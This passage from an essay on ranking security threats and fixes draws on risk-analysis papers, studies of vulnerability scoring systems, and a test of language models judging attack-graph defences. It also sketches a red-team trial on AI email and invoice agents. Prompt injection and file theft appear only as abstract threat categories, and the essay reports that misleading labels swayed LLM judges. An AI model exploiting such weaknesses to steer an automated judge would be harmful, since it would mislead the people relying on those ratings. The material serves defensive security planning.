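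Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, show that an attacker's research can change which defence is best. In their example, an attack on target A has a 30% chance of success and an attack on target B has a 60% chance. The targets could be two port cities, and a successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one city heavily, reducing the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, reducing the deaths to 200,000 in either city. The attacker can make only one attack and wants it to succeed.

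If the attacker knows only the 30% and 60% figures, he chooses B, and the defender should protect B heavily. But if he can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and attacks A instead. With Brown and Cox's numbers, the expected deaths are:

| What the attacker can find out | B protected heavily | Both protected lightly |
|---|---|---|
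| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether an attack on B would succeed | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each attack would succeed | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The last row assumes that the attacker chooses A if both attacks would work, and neither if both would fail. A defender who doesn't know which row applies can't calculate a single correct probability for each attack. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option with the least bad worst case, which here means protecting both cities lightly. But this choice doubles the expected deaths if the attacker can find out nothing.

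**Past success rates can mislead.** Brown and Cox also illustrate this with hypothetical records of two types of attack, A and B, by skilled and ordinary attackers.

| | Successes with type A | Successes with type B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

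Both groups of attackers succeed more often with type B. Type A's overall success rate is about four times as high only because skilled attackers mostly choose it. A defender who sees only the last row would defend against type A. If that defence makes skilled attackers switch to type B, their success rate nearly doubles. A company could make the same mistake by comparing how often prompt injections succeed by email and through shared documents without considering who uses each route.

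An attacker who learns how the defender ranks attacks can make the ranking wrong, for example by avoiding the highest-ranked attacks because the defender has probably prepared for them. An attacker who trusts the defender's analysis might instead choose the attack the defender considers most likely to succeed. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their lists secret, but attackers can still test the defences themselves.

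### How many attackers choose their targets carefully

These examples matter less if most attackers are opportunists. Brown and Cox accept that fixed probabilities suit hazards that don't react to defences, such as earthquakes. Someone who sends the same hidden instructions to 10,000 companies is similar, because if one company blocks the message, the sender will probably rely on the other 9,999. When an assistant runs up costs because it is stuck in a loop, there may be no attacker.

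A company can therefore reasonably use fixed likelihoods for runaway costs and for most mass emails. Mass attackers do eventually change their methods, but in response to what most companies do rather than to one company's fixes. The company has less reason to use fixed likelihoods for the theft of files worth $1 million, because people will study a target to steal something that valuable.

Ezell, who had defended the threat formula with several colleagues, replied to Brown and Cox that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answer that analysts can't consider information they don't have. Ezell also objected that toy examples don't prove the alternative methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox respond that a single counterexample is enough to refute a general claim. They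 are right, but a company deciding whether to build a two-level model would want to know how often fixed probabilities lead to a bad choice, and a counterexample doesn't show that.

### Cheap fixes and Shostack's case against early prioritisation

If the company can afford every fix, the order hardly matters. If an administrator can set a usage cap in ten minutes, the company should set one, wherever it ranks. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Zen and the art of not quantifying risk* points out that the work a fix requires depends mainly on the change, not on the size of the risk. A minor risk can therefore take more work to fix than a serious one. Even when money is short, better analysis may not pay for itself. For the email assistant, choosing the best pair of fixes instead of the top two is worth $19,000 a year, so a $100,000 study would take more than five years to recover its cost.

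Adam Shostack specialises in *threat modelling*, the structured search for what could go wrong with a system. His *Risk Is Not a Hammer, and Most Hazards Aren't Nails* (2025) argues that most security teams should spend less effort on managing risk, or none. He would look instead at properties such as what a fix costs and who pays for it. He told a conference in November 2025 that trying to measure and manage risk wastes time and effort, according to SC Media's *OWASP Global AppSec*.

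His argument about timing is more moderate. In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)*, he describes a meeting on securing AI systems where people repeatedly called for a focus on high-priority threats. He worries that teams that start this way will prioritise whatever comes to mind first, and may stop looking once they have found a few serious threats or the budget seems fully committed. If they misjudge a threat and drop it, they may never reconsider it.

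Dropping low-value fixes early is riskier when threats are linked. In the example with two routes, closing either route alone saves little, so a team could discard both fixes and never discover that together they are the best option.

Shostack would separate the question "what can go wrong" from "what are we going to do about it", and set priorities only as part of the second. To answer the first, a team might draw how data moves through the system and check each part against STRIDE, a list of six general kinds of threat. He doubts that such a general list finds more threats to language models than brainstorming does, and expects a method designed for these models to find more specific threats. He also wants teams to state whose losses they are ranking. Much academic research has studied model theft, which matters greatly to the companies that make the models, but perhaps less to everyone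 else than a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting.

In Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Modeling and Risk Assessment*, Shostack agrees with fellow security specialist Wendy Nather that probability is important, and questions only when a team should judge it. *Risk Management and Threat Modeling*, on the same blog, supports using risk management for threats that a team can't easily address.

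This is good advice for a single system, where a complete search may take a few days. A company with 200 AI products and two security staff can't search them all at once, so it already has to set priorities when it decides which to examine first. If the fixes cost the same, as they do for the email assistant, it also needs at least a rough estimate of what each would save.

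## Whether adjusted scores have led to better decisions

The calculations for the email assistant show how a better ranking could save money, but their figures are hypothetical. Evidence from practice could show that an adjusted ranking predicts later harm better than the usual one, or that different assessors reach the same adjusted score for the same threat. It could also show that the fixes a team chooses with adjusted scores reduce losses more, for the same cost, than the fixes it would otherwise have chosen.

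A score can pass one of these tests and fail another. If every assessor rates every threat 5, they agree perfectly but the ranking is useless. A ranking that predicts losses well can also be a poor guide to which fix saves the most. Of the email assistant's three threats, prompt injection has the smallest expected loss, but stopping it saves nearly five times as much as capping usage costs. A cascade factor that moved prompt injection above usage costs would make the ranking a worse predictor of losses but a better guide to what to fix. Comparing scores with later attacks therefore can't show whether such a factor is worth including.

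### How far scoring systems disagree

Most of the evidence concerns scores for weaknesses in ordinary software. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared four scoring systems on 600 weaknesses that Microsoft disclosed between April and July 2024:

- CVSS measures severity.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will use a weakness within 30 days.
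- The Exploitability Index estimates the chance of exploitation from a weakness's description and the product's history.
- Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that leads to one of four recommended actions, from "track" to "act".

Only five weaknesses appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. This is even less agreement than it seems, because ties extended CVSS's list to 198 entries, and SSVC's to 279 if the affected systems were essential to the organisation. Four unrelated lists of such lengths would share about three weaknesses by chance.

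Koscinski and colleagues also divided the scores into bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was between −0.01 and 0.03 for every pair of systems. This result is less informative, because two systems can rank weaknesses identically and still have a kappa near zero if one gives mostly high scores, as CVSS does, and the other mostly low ones, as EPSS does. The rank correlations, which aren't affected by this difference, were weak to moderate between CVSS and the two systems that estimate exploitation.

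Some disagreement between the systems is also intentional. If severity and probability always ranked threats in the same order, a team would have no reason to multiply them. The comparison shows that a company's priorities depend heavily on which system it uses, but it doesn't test whether assessors agree, since each system measures something different.

Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, made a similar comparison on a network where one exploit had led to another. In December 2015, attackers got into Ukrainian power companies through phishing emails, worked their way to the controls and cut power to up to 225,000 customers. The companies' exact network is not public, so the team reconstructed a simplified version. They collected 659 records of weaknesses in its software and analysed the 113 scored under both CVSS version 2 and version 3.

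The two versions of CVSS differed by an average of 1.5 points for the same weakness, and by as much as 5.7. EPSS agreed fairly closely with IronMiner, a commercial score for the threat of exploitation (a rank correlation of 0.77), but both agreed only moderately with CVSS. This suggests that the disagreements reflect what each system measures, not just noise. Three of the study's six authors work for Lockheed Martin, which sells IronMiner.

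Only the SSVC ratings reflected a component's place in the attack graph, but 621 of the 659 records fell into the lowest category, so these ratings could hardly change the order. Hellsten and colleagues did not compare any ranking with the route the attackers took in 2015. They suggest a combined score may work better and offer two formulas, but leave testing to later work. Koscinski and colleagues advise against simply averaging scores from different systems, because this may add confusion.

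### Whether high scores predict attacks

Koscinski and colleagues also checked the scores against the US agency CISA's public catalogue of weaknesses that attackers are known to have used. The catalogue included 13 of the 600 Microsoft weaknesses. Of those 13, 12 had a CVSS score of at least 7, but so did more than half of all 600. SSVC's results are not predictions, because the assessors used the catalogue to decide which weaknesses attackers were already exploiting.

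EPSS gave nine of the 13 a probability below 10% and had no score yet for three others. Of all 1,226 weaknesses in the catalogue, only 20% had ever scored 50% or more on EPSS before CISA listed them. Koscinski and colleagues conclude that EPSS often fails to identify exploited weaknesses in advance.

This conclusion may be too harsh. If 1,000 weaknesses each have a 5% chance of exploitation, attackers will exploit about 50 of them, and the 5% scores for those 50 will still have been correct. To test the scores, researchers have to check whether attackers exploited about 5% of all the weaknesses scored at 5%, but the larger check covered only exploited weaknesses. Similarly, one theft would not prove that the email assistant's 2% likelihood for document misuse was wrong.

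### Filters that reduce the workload

*Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) included both exploited and unexploited weaknesses. The title refers to chaining filters, not exploits. A weakness passes the first filter if it is in CISA's catalogue or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. It counts as urgent if it also has a CVSS score of at least 7.

They applied this rule to 28,377 weaknesses published between April 2022 and April 2023, including 90 that security companies had reported as attacked. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report.

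| Rule for marking a weakness urgent | Marked urgent | Exploited weaknesses included (of 90) |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of at least 7 | 16,182 | 81 |
| EPSS of at least 0.088 | about 900 | 44 |
| In CISA's catalogue | about 105 | 78 |
| All three sources combined | about 850 | 77 |

Compared with CVSS alone, the combined rule reduces the urgent list by about 95% and misses only four more exploited weaknesses. This saves a lot of work for a team that currently treats every high CVSS score as urgent.

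But CISA's catalogue alone did better still, including one more exploited weakness than the combined rule in a list about one-eighth as long. Shimizu and Hashimoto say that combining the catalogue with EPSS finds 48 exploited weaknesses that neither finds individually. By their own figures, however, the catalogue alone found 41 of these and EPSS alone found the other seven. Adding EPSS therefore raised the catalogue's total from 78 to 85, and the severity filter then reduced it to 77.

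Shimizu and Hashimoto also had the advantage of hindsight. They used the catalogue and EPSS scores from 30 April 2023, the last day of the period, when many of the attacks had already happened. A team working in 2022 would have had less information. The catalogue records past attacks, so its success here is mostly a sign that CISA and security companies report the same attacks.

Neither filter accounts for what a weakness could lead to. The severity filter would exclude a minor weakness that could lead to a serious one, even if attackers were already using the minor one. The study supports filtering to shorten a long list, but it is not evidence for or against a cascade factor.

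### What happened to the Scope rating in CVSS

Version 3 of CVSS, released in 2015, had a field called *Scope* for harm beyond the weak component. Assessors marked Scope "changed" if an exploit could affect resources outside the authority of the component that contained the weakness, such as the computer that hosts a flawed virtual machine, and "unchanged" otherwise.

The choice of Scope noticeably affected the score. Suppose a weakness lets an outsider read all of a system's confidential data over the internet, without a password or any action by a user. Under the version 3 formula, this weakness scores 7.5 if Scope is unchanged and 8.6 if it is changed.

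People did not apply the field consistently. Hellsten and colleagues cite a survey of 196 professional CVSS users, by Wunder and colleagues, in which different people rated the same weakness differently and the same person sometimes rated it differently later. This was largely because some definitions, such as that of Scope, were ambiguous. Version 3.1 kept the formulas but was meant to clarify the definitions.

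Version 4 replaced Scope with separate ratings for harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems. A clearer definition of Scope would not have been enough, because the yes-or-no field had the same value whether a flaw slightly affected one neighbouring system or brought down a whole network, and version 3 had only one set of impact ratings for both kinds of harm. With separate ratings, an assessor can record that a flaw does little damage where it occurs and a great deal elsewhere.

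Assessors still have to decide where one system ends and another begins, which may be harder for AI agents than for virtual machines. For the email assistant, one assessor might treat the model, the mailbox and the document store as a single system, and so count a theft of files as causing no harm to other systems. Another might treat the document store as separate, and could then give a different score even if both agreed on every fact about the attack.

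Assessors would probably disagree in similar ways about a cascade factor if they had only a general scale such as "low" to "high". They should agree more on a narrower question, such as whether the assistant can open confidential files while it handles outside mail, because an engineer can check the answer. The limited evidence for AI systems also suggests that agreement is a problem. In Hossain and colleagues' test of add-ons for AI agents, the average score depended heavily on which language model did the rating.

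### Language models as judges of sets of fixes

Malacaria and Zhang (2026), in *Structured but Fragile*, compared whole sets of fixes, so their study is the closest of these to a test of savings. However, they calculated the reduction in risk from a model and did not observe any attacks. They drew seven attack graphs based on known kinds of attack, such as ransomware, and gave the defender up to four budgets for each.

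For each budget, they compared eight sets of fixes. An optimisation program chose one, four language models chose one each, two simple rules supplied two more, and the last was deliberately poor. They measured each set's risk as the attacker's probability of success along the best path still available. Four language models then rated the sets from 1 (very bad) to 6 (excellent), without knowing how each had been chosen.

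The table shows the rank correlation between calculated risk and the judges' ratings. A good set of fixes has a low risk and should get a high rating, so a correlation near −1 means the judges agreed with the calculation.

| Attack graph | Nodes | Paths | Available fixes | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial plant, small version | 6 | 2 | 5 | −0.867 |
| Ransomware | 7 | 2 | 37 | −0.581 |
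| Industrial plant, large version | 15 | 12 | 16 | −0.731 |
| Software supply chain | 14 | 1 | 13 | −0.558 |
| Cloud services | 15 | 6 | 11 | −0.355 |
| Shop payment terminals | 20 | 12 | 13 | −0.315 |
| Container platform | 30 | 44 | 17 | −0.266 |

Agreement was strongest on the smallest graph and weakest on the largest, but size doesn't fully explain the differences. The judges agreed with the calculation much more closely on the large industrial graph than on the cloud graph, although both have 15 nodes and the industrial one has twice as many paths. The ransomware graph is tiny but has 37 possible fixes, which may have made the sets of fixes harder to compare. Seven graphs are too few to separate the effects of size, number of fixes and subject.

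The judges also undervalued good answers on the larger graphs. Claude's sets were the closest to the optimum of those that language models had chosen, but on the last three graphs in the table, the judges ranked them about two places lower than their calculated risk justified. On the first four, the average difference was a tenth of a place.

**Labels changed the ratings.** When Malacaria and Zhang labelled the deliberately poor set "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. With that label, it outscored the unlabelled best set in 26% of comparisons, and in 71% when the instructions asked for numerical scores and did not mention risk reduction. A company that uses a language model to score threats or fixes should therefore hide any names that suggest the answer.

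**Removing the graph reversed the judges' preference.** One of the simple rules chose the individually most effective fixes and ignored where they acted in the graph. In a version of the test that hid the names of the fixes, the judges gave this rule's sets an average of 3.77 and the optimal sets 4.77. Without the graph, they gave the rule's sets 5.42 and the optimal sets 4.31. They made the same mistake as a team that ranks fixes one at a time, preferring strong individual fixes to a set that blocks the attacker's routes. This is good evidence that judges, at least when they are language models, need to see the links between threats.

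The evidence that the optimal sets would reduce real losses is weaker. The model assumes that every step of an attack succeeds unless a fix acts on it, and that several fixes on the same step work independently. It also counts only the attacker's best path, so it gives no credit for blocking a slightly worse one. Malacaria and Zhang assigned the effectiveness of each fix themselves and describe the optimum as a reference point, not the correct answer for a real company. Newer language models may also judge large graphs better than the four they tested.

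### What a test on AI systems would involve

Research on setting priorities rarely measures savings directly. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jiang, Oo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 82 studies, of which 20 used measures that combine several kinds of risk or cover a whole system. Researchers checked their methods with controlled experiments in 33 studies, case studies in 27, simulations in 13 and interviews in six. The controlled experiments mostly tested how accurate or efficient a method was, not how much a company would lose after following its advice.

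No published study appears to have tested a cascade or correlation factor on AI systems by fixing the scores first and then observing what happened. A company could record its scores today, but it would probably see too few incidents to test them. About 2% of Microsoft weaknesses appear in CISA's catalogue. If attackers exploited the same share of a company's list of 200 threats, it would see only about four incidents.

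A trial in a test environment could produce results sooner. Researchers could build 50 different AI agents, such as email assistants and systems that pay invoices, and give them fake files and accounts with assigned dollar values. Two assessors would independently score the threats to each agent by likelihood times impact, and two others would do the same with a cascade factor added. Researchers could then compare the scores within each pair to see how closely the assessors agreed.

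The researchers would then make three copies of each agent. They would leave one unrepaired and spend the same amount on repairing each of the other two, choosing fixes with the usual scores for one and the adjusted scores for the other. Hired attackers would have a fixed time to attack each copy, without knowing how the researchers had chosen the fixes. The agents would also process ordinary work so that accidental failures could occur. The researchers would use losses on the unrepaired copies to measure how well each ranking predicted harm, and compare the two repaired copies to see which ranking prevented more losses.

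The researchers could also record how long each attack took. Jiang and colleagues describe a study that did this for conventional systems. It compared the time attackers needed in actual attacks with two kinds of score, one based on a system's weakest point and one that combined all its weaknesses. Time can reveal a difference even when every attack eventually succeeds, but an attack that takes twice as long may cost the company just as much.

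Suppose attackers steal files from 40% of the agents whose repairs were prioritised using the usual scores, and from 15% of those whose repairs were prioritised using the adjusted scores. With 50 agents in each group, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. Fifty copies of a single agent would not be enough, because their results would be correlated.

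Before paying attackers, the researchers could check how often the two rankings lead to different fixes. OWASP's adjustment changed the order of only one pair among its ten examples. If the rankings led to the same fixes for 40 of the 50 agents, only the other ten could show a difference in savings, so the researchers would need more agents.

The trial would also need to control for the extra time that adjusting scores takes. Assessors who add a cascade factor think longer about each threat, and might choose better fixes for that reason alone. Another pair of assessors could spend the same extra time reviewing their ordinary scores, and the researchers could use those reviewed scores to repair a fourth copy of each agent.
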